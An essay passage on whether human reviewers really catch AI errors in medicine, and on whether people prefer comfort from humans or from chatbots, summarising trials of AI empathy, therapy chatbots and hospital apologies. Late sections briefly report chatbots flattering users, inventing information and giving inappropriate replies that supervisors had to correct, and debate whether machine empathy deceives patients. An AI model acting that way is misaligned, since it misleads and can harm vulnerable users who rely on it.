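Experience seems to protect people against bad advice, as Dratsch's radiologists showed. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a small simulation of breast imaging, also found that more advanced trainees were far less likely to follow the machine's wrong advice. Yet employers are cutting the junior jobs that provide this experience, so good reviewers may be scarce once today's consultants retire.

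Hospitals might not need skilled reviewers by the time the current ones have retired. If the machine's error rate has fallen to 0.2% by then, even a skilled reviewer could easily do more harm than good. The danger is greatest earlier, while machines still make errors worth catching and the people who could catch them are retiring.

### Ways to make review real

Green argued that agencies should have to prove that human oversight works before relying on it. An agency could do so by planting errors among a reviewer's cases and counting how many she finds. Airports already test security staff by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2007) found that people searching for rare objects in a laboratory missed fewer of them after short bursts of practice with many targets and full feedback.

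Planted errors also give reviewers feedback, which real work rarely provides in time. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the studies in Vaccaro's first analysis and found that only 10 of 74 had told participants in any condition whether their answers were right. When the AI explained its answers but participants got no feedback, the human and AI together did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. With both explanations and feedback, they did 0.30 better, though that estimate is uncertain. No study had varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between the studies could explain the result.

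To measure how well a doctor catches the machine's errors, a hospital would need to plant many of them. If she finds eight out of 20, her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 64%. The hospital would also need to include reports known to be correct, to measure how often she introduces errors into them, and a reliable way to remove the planted errors before they reach a patient.

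Limiting the caseload is simpler. Since the early 1990s, American rules have allowed a technician to examine at most 100 cervical smear slides a day, over at least eight hours, or almost five minutes each. In a small pilot study from 2015, radiologists who read scans at twice their normal speed missed major findings in 27% of cases, compared with 10% at normal speed. A limit gives reviewers time to check each case, but it doesn't ensure that they pay attention. It also reduces the savings that led the hospital to buy the machine.

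Reviewers could also judge each case before seeing the machine's answer. Suppose a doctor is wrong on 5% of scans and the machine on 2%, and their errors are unrelated. In 1,000 scans, they disagree on 68 and are both wrong on one. If a second doctor settles 90% of the disagreements correctly, about eight errors remain, compared with 20 for the machine alone. But at six minutes a scan, the first doctor needs 100 hours instead of 8.3. Real errors also tend to overlap, because some scans are hard for everyone. In Everett's trial, doctors improved whether they judged first or second, so the order matters less than one might hope when the same doctor makes the final decision.

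Reviewing only the cases most likely to be wrong takes less time. Suppose the 100 reports with the machine's lowest confidence scores contain 14 of its 20 errors. The doctor can then spend five minutes on each in the same 8.3 hours. If that raises her catch rate to 80% and she still introduces errors into 1% of the correct reports she reviews, the total falls from 20 errors to about ten.

Whether a human reviewer can catch the machine's errors depends on how well the machine can identify where it is likely to be wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes two AI systems with almost the same accuracy. To reach the same level of reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

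Other machines can also help direct attention. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 72 doctors in which errors were again planted in three of six recommendations, this time from ChatGPT-5.1. Some doctors also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest. This is one of the few remedies tested in a randomised trial, though it left doctors relying on other language models to decide when to distrust ChatGPT.

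Consultants often recommend recording overrides. Deloitte's *AI Workforce Transformation* suggests that banks document each override, train staff on cases where the model was wrong, and treat a falling override rate as a warning. It offers invented examples rather than evidence. The rate could fall because reviewers have stopped paying attention, but it would also be expected to fall if the model were improving. Override records become informative when someone later checks whether the reviewer or the model was right.

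Any of these measures can fail when reviewers have too much to check. McClune mentions a report that several contractors who graded answers for OpenAI lost their jobs for having an AI do the grading.

A reviewer who can stop the machine may prevent errors she would otherwise have to catch one at a time. Suppose a software update makes the machine misread images from one make of scanner, which adds ten errors a day. A doctor who catches 40% of them corrects four and misses six each day. If she notices the pattern on the first day and can switch the machine off for that scanner, she prevents all the later errors. None of the trials described here gave reviewers this power, so its value in practice is hard to judge. It would probably depend on whether the hospital punished reviewers for false alarms.

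STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, requires each submission to its 2027 meeting to include a video of an author explaining the work. Its programme committee says in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The conference's public list showed 1,665 submissions in November 2026, about twice as many as in earlier years, so the requirement hasn't deterred many people. There is no evidence yet on whether the videos improve the papers, and an author could read out a script written by AI.

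The video tests whether a person understands the work. Zhu and colleagues argue that people who answer for a machine's decisions need to understand the work even when their review no longer makes the results more accurate. A hospital could pick a few signed reports each week and ask the doctor who signed each one to explain to a colleague, with the scan in front of them, why she agreed with the machine. That would take minutes, and a doctor who had signed without looking would struggle to explain.

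## Whether people want comfort from a human

A patient might still want a doctor's company when the doctor's review no longer makes the diagnosis more accurate. Imas's case for human work depends on people wanting this enough to pay for it, and he said he had no data. Psychologists have run experiments on related questions, testing which messages people find more empathetic, whether they would rather be comforted by a human or a machine, and which helps them more. In several of these experiments, people rated the machine's messages higher but still chose the human.

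### Ratings of kind words

People usually find messages from AI more empathetic than messages from humans when they don't know who wrote them. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* reviews eight studies that measured empathy in medicine. In one from 2023, clinicians read answers to 195 questions that patients had posted on Reddit. They rated 45.1% of ChatGPT's answers as empathetic, compared with 4.6% of the doctors'. The doctors were answering strangers, so this is a poor test of how they talk to their own patients.

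*Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) found that raters judged AI responses more compassionate than even those of trained crisis responders. AI also kept its lead over human writers when raters knew who wrote each response. A meta-analysis cited in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) put AI's advantage in short messages at 0.55 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, a random AI message would be rated higher than a random human one about 65% of the time.

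But people also care who they think wrote a reply. Hebrew University of Jerusalem's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI* (2025) describes nine studies by Matan Rubin, Anat Perry and colleagues, with 6,282 participants. AI wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that a person had written theirs. Those participants found the replies more empathetic and supportive, though less so if they suspected that the person had used AI. According to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, what participants were told about the writer made almost no difference to how they rated replies that only showed understanding. It mattered when a reply expressed shared feelings or concern, which people seem to doubt a machine can have.

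Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, found a weaker penalty for AI in two preregistered experiments with 641 and 500 participants. People rated advice for someone whose relationship might be ending, and the researchers varied both the real author and the label. In the first experiment the label had no significant effect. In the second, the AI label lowered ratings of overall quality and of shared feeling, but AI's advice still scored higher for quality overall. These are the average ratings in the first experiment, out of 5, when the labels were true:

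| | Human advice, labelled human | AI advice, labelled AI |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 3.64 | 3.91 |
| Understands the person's feelings | 3.58 | 3.98 |
| Shares those feelings | 3.46 | 3.23 |
| Wants to help | 3.96 | 4.13 |

Humans came out ahead only on shared feeling, where the experiment found no reliable difference between human and AI writing.

Rubin's participants described their own experiences, while Festor and colleagues asked people to judge advice meant for someone else. That may explain much of the disagreement, since who wrote a message probably matters more to the person receiving it than to an onlooker. Festor and colleagues also used only the texts that sounded most human. They suggest that people in palliative care might be more reluctant to accept empathy from a machine.

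### Choosing a person or a machine

In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026), 691 people across four studies chose between a human's reply and an AI's, and the reply came from the source they picked. They chose the human 57.1%, 57.8%, 62.1% and 58.4% of the time. Yet in every study they rated the AI's replies as more empathetic and said these made them feel more heard.

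In the first two studies, undergraduates wrote the human replies, and AI replies scored more than 0.8 points higher on a seven-point scale. The third study used human replies selected for quality, some written by crisis responders, and the gap shrank to about 0.2. So AI's large advantage in some experiments is partly due to mediocre human writing.

Shi and colleagues got the opposite result when they offered a text conversation instead of a single reply. Between 63% and 76% of their participants preferred to talk to an AI. Those who did expected a human to be slightly more supportive but much more judgemental. The human on offer was a stranger, and in a later study that didn't specify this, most people wanted a human:

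| What people chose | Human on offer | Share choosing the human |
|---|---|---|
| A written reply (Wenger and colleagues) | A stranger | 57–62% of choices |
| A text conversation (Shi and colleagues) | A stranger | 25–37% of people |
| Someone to discuss personal issues with (Shi and colleagues) | Anyone | 82% of people, who could also choose AI |

None of these experiments offered people their own doctor, who is neither a stranger nor a friend. A patient who is ashamed of his drinking might find it easier to tell a machine, while one who has seen the same doctor for ten years may want to hear a diagnosis only from her.

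Preferences also changed quickly. Shi and colleagues randomly assigned people to talk to a stranger or an AI for five minutes, regardless of which they had asked for. Afterward, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI chose AI for the next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. AI got clearly better ratings than humans only from people who had asked for AI. People who had wanted a human but got an AI mostly rated it about the same as others rated their human partners.

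In the later study, run with OpenAI, 981 people talked to ChatGPT every day for four weeks. The share who would choose AI to discuss personal issues rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. Preferences barely changed among those assigned to impersonal topics. This supports the view that patients could get used to comfort from machines, though about three quarters would still choose a human at the end of the study.

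### What a 60% preference would mean for jobs

The people who chose a human in these experiments didn't have to pay for one. A hospital patient might have to choose between a machine that is free and instant and a doctor who costs money and requires a wait. The 60% figure is therefore closer to an upper limit on demand than an estimate of it, at least for the everyday comfort these experiments offered.

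Suppose 600 of 1,000 patients would choose a doctor over a machine if both were free, and the maximum each would pay for the doctor ranges evenly from $0 to $120. At $90 for half an hour, the price assumed earlier, only 150 would pay. At $22.50, the cost of half an hour with a nurse, about 490 would, provided they liked the nurse as much as the doctor. A majority preference for humans could therefore support many jobs for nurses and few for doctors. The $120 maximum is invented, and some frightened patients would surely pay far more, but the percentage of patients who prefer a human is not enough to calculate demand.

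In research reported by the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, participants were willing to wait days or weeks for a human reply when they could have had one from a chatbot immediately. Some chose to wait just to have a person read about their experience, without any reply. Their willingness to wait is good evidence that they valued something besides the words. But someone who is frightened at three in the morning can talk to a machine then and a nurse at nine, and may need less of the nurse's time.

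Many people already use AI for emotional support. Shi and colleagues cite figures suggesting that around 25% of people have done so, although only about 3% of conversations with general-purpose models are for this purpose. Festor and colleagues cite a December 2025 report that a third of UK citizens had used AI this way, and a survey in which 52% of American teenagers regularly used AI as a conversation partner. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a survey of 1,060 teenagers that asked a narrower question, in which only 12% used AI companions for emotional or mental health support. These figures don't prove that people prefer AI to a human, since many of those who use it have nobody else to talk to.

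### Whether it helps

Trials of AI support mostly measure symptoms of depression and anxiety, which isn't quite the same as measuring consolation. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, 2025) tested a chatbot called Therabot on 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. After four and eight weeks, symptoms had fallen more among its users than among people on a waiting list. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that users' depression symptoms fell by 51% on average, but that overstates the chatbot's effect, because people on waiting lists often improve too.

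In a trial of the therapy chatbot Therabot, users rated their relationship with it about as highly as patients rate theirs with a human therapist. But staff were supervising the chatbot, and they had to step in 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts and correct 13 inappropriate replies.

Comparing an AI with a waiting list also can't show whether a human would have helped more. In *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues assigned 995 distressed Israeli students to an AI platform, face-to-face group therapy or a waiting list for 12 weeks. On a 21-point anxiety scale, the AI group improved by 2.17 points more than the therapy group and 2.15 more than the waiting list. The AI did better than a human treatment, but the similar gaps imply that this treatment reduced anxiety no more than waiting did, and its students had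 to share the therapist's attention.

A machine may not need special training to have these effects. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) compared a therapy chatbot, ordinary ChatGPT and no treatment among 147 adults. After three weeks, both chatbots lowered scores on one depression scale by nearly half a standard deviation compared with no treatment, but neither had a significant effect on anxiety or well-being. The therapy chatbot did no better than ChatGPT. Nobody reported any harm, but the trial was small and excluded people in psychiatric treatment.

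Together, the trials suggest a small benefit. *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a review of 20 trials in which generative AI reduced depression by 0.21 standard deviations and had no significant effect on anxiety. At that size, the average user would be less depressed than about 58% of the comparison group. A stricter statistical test left this result in doubt, and 14 of the 20 trials had a high risk of bias. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* found a larger effect on depression (0.40) but none on anxiety. *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial in which a chatbot made no difference to the anxiety or depression of new and expectant mothers over a year.

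Whether people feel less lonely is a more direct test of comfort than how they rate the empathy in a message. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial in which 296 first-term university students each did one daily activity for two weeks. They texted another student they didn't know, chatted with an AI friend or wrote a one-sentence journal entry. Only the students who texted each other became less lonely, by around 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. This was despite the chatbot expressing more empathy than the students did and easing bad moods better than the journal. Ratings of empathetic wording may therefore poorly predict what helps people in the long run.

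The comparison wasn't perfectly fair to Sam. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* points out that the paired students had met briefly in person, and that Sam may not have remembered earlier conversations. In an older study, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people felt less lonely right after talking to a companion chatbot, so these chatbots may provide real but brief relief.

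Ruo-Ning Li, who led the trial of the chatbot Sam, thinks it failed because students couldn't care for it in return. If she is right, the result is little evidence that doctors would do better than a chatbot, because patients rarely comfort their doctors. A friend or a support group might relieve loneliness better than either.

Researchers know less about harm. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) cites a study that linked heavier chatbot use to more loneliness, more emotional dependence and less contact with people, though this may be because lonely people use chatbots more. SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026) describes an August 2026 review of 119 papers that listed 22 types of harm to mental health from chatbots. The reviewers couldn't say how often problems such as flattery or made-up information occur, or how much they affect users.

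### Bad news, dying and grief

These experiments mostly involve everyday troubles. In one of the situations used by Wenger and colleagues, participants imagined finding that their father had died in his sleep. But none of the experiments recruited people who had just lost someone or received a terminal diagnosis, so they leave out the moments when a preference for humans might be strongest.

Patricia Parker and colleagues (2001) asked 351 cancer patients how they would like doctors to give them bad news. They cared most about what the doctor told them, including whether the doctor knew the latest research, and less about emotional support. A machine could supply much of that information.

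Comfort can also be quick. Linda Fogarty and colleagues (1999) showed 210 women a video of a doctor discussing treatment for advanced breast cancer. Those who saw a version with about 40 extra seconds of compassionate remarks felt less anxious afterwards than the others. They were watching someone else's consultation, so real patients may need longer. But if a minute of kindness provides much of the comfort patients need, demand for consolation won't keep many doctors busy.

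A family's reaction in California in 2019 suggests that people want comfort from a human who is in the room with them. Ernest Quintana, aged 78, was in hospital with failing lungs when a robot rolled into his room with a doctor on its video screen. The doctor told him that he might not live long enough to go home. Quintana had trouble hearing, so his granddaughter had to repeat the news to him. The family was furious that the doctor hadn't come in person, although the hospital said that other doctors had already spoken to them face to face.

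Some bereaved people do turn to machines. Anna Xygkou and colleagues (2023) interviewed ten mourners who had used chatbots, some of them to imitate the person who had died. The mourners valued being able to talk at any hour without feeling judged or wearing out their friends. The sample was small and included only people who had chosen to use a chatbot, so it can't show what other mourners would want.

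### Whether comfort without feeling is deceptive

When a friend says "I'm so sorry", it normally means the friend feels something and is willing to help. Critics such as Perry argue that a machine produces the same words without the feeling or the willingness, so its empathy is fake. Mindful AI reports a comparison with placebos, which can relieve pain but which doctors may not present as real drugs. On this argument, the machine's comfort is real but depends on a false impression, and the benefit doesn't justify the deception.

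Comfort doesn't seem to require a lie, however. Participants in Wenger and colleagues' experiments knew when an AI had written to them and still said its replies comforted them. Even placebos can work without deception. Ted Kaptchuk and colleagues (2010) gave 80 people with irritable bowel syndrome either no treatment or pills openly described as placebos. Of those who took the pills, 59% reported adequate relief, compared with 35% of those who got no treatment.

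The critics reasonably respond that people can know a label without understanding it. Wenger and colleagues found that participants thought the AI had put more effort into its replies than the humans had. Perhaps participants answered as if the AI were a person because the question made little sense otherwise. But if they imagined a machine working hard on their behalf, the label hadn't corrected that false impression.

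Defenders of AI empathy judge it by whether the recipient feels cared for. *Do you feel like (A)I feel?*, a reply to Perry, argues that the value of empathy doesn't depend only on what the recipient believes about its source. For example, a parent's empathy is good for a child even if the child doubts that it is genuine. The example supports this claim, but it is an odd way to defend machine empathy, because the parent really does care.

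People fake empathy too. A doctor at the end of a long shift may say "I'm so sorry" and feel nothing, and few patients would call her a liar. One difference is that her words commit her to something. If she says she is there for the patient and then ignores his calls, he can fairly complain that she didn't mean it.

A hospital could avoid the most obvious falsehoods by having its machine say "many people find this frightening" instead of "I know how you feel." It might lose little by doing so, since Rubin and Perry's participants gave a machine less credit for claims of shared feeling.

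Presenting a machine's words as a person's is the most obvious deception, but people can also object when the source is disclosed. In February 2023, an office at Vanderbilt University emailed students about a fatal shooting at another university and disclosed in a note at the bottom that it had paraphrased ChatGPT. Students were appalled because they had expected someone to take the trouble to write to them, and an associate dean apologised.

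### Who can apologise

An apology comforts people partly because someone accepts responsibility, whereas a machine could offer only sympathy. The law professor Jennifer Robbennolt (2003) asked 145 people to imagine that a cyclist had injured them and offered to pay their costs. With no apology, 52% were inclined to accept the offer. That rose to 73% when the cyclist admitted fault, but fell to 35% when the cyclist only expressed sympathy.

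Some hospitals have a policy of apologising for errors. In 2001 the University of Michigan's hospitals began to investigate injuries, tell patients about errors, apologise, and offer compensation when the care had been at fault. Allen Kachalia and colleagues (2010) found that lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75 a month per 100,000 patient visits and other contacts. New claims also fell, and cases closed faster. But malpractice claims were falling elsewhere in Michigan too, and the study had no comparison group.

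A later study by Kachalia and colleagues (2018) compared four Massachusetts hospitals that adopted a similar programme with hospitals that hadn't. New claims and legal costs improved at some of the four, and liability didn't get worse at any of them. This result is weaker than Michigan's but probably more reliable. Neither study can separate the effect of the apology from the effects of the explanation and money that came with it.

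Apologising to patients without giving them an explanation or compensation may backfire. Many American states stop patients from using a doctor's apology as evidence in court, though most of these laws protect only expressions of sympathy. Benjamin McMichael and colleagues (2019) found that such laws didn't reduce malpractice claims, and that doctors who don't perform surgery became more likely to face a lawsuit. An apology alone may have alerted some patients to an error.

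Jennifer Moore and colleagues (2017) interviewed 30 patients and relatives who had been through hospital programmes of this kind. The interviewees wanted the senior doctor in charge of their care to listen to them without interrupting. They also wanted to know what the hospital had done to prevent the same thing from happening again, but 24 of the 30 said they had heard nothing about that.

After a machine misses a tumour, the doctor who spent a minute and a half on its report can tell the patient, "I signed this without looking at your scan, and I'm sorry." That is true and hard to say, and it may make the patient angrier. The manager who set the time limit also has something to apologise for, and unlike the doctor, he can promise that the next person's scan will get more time.
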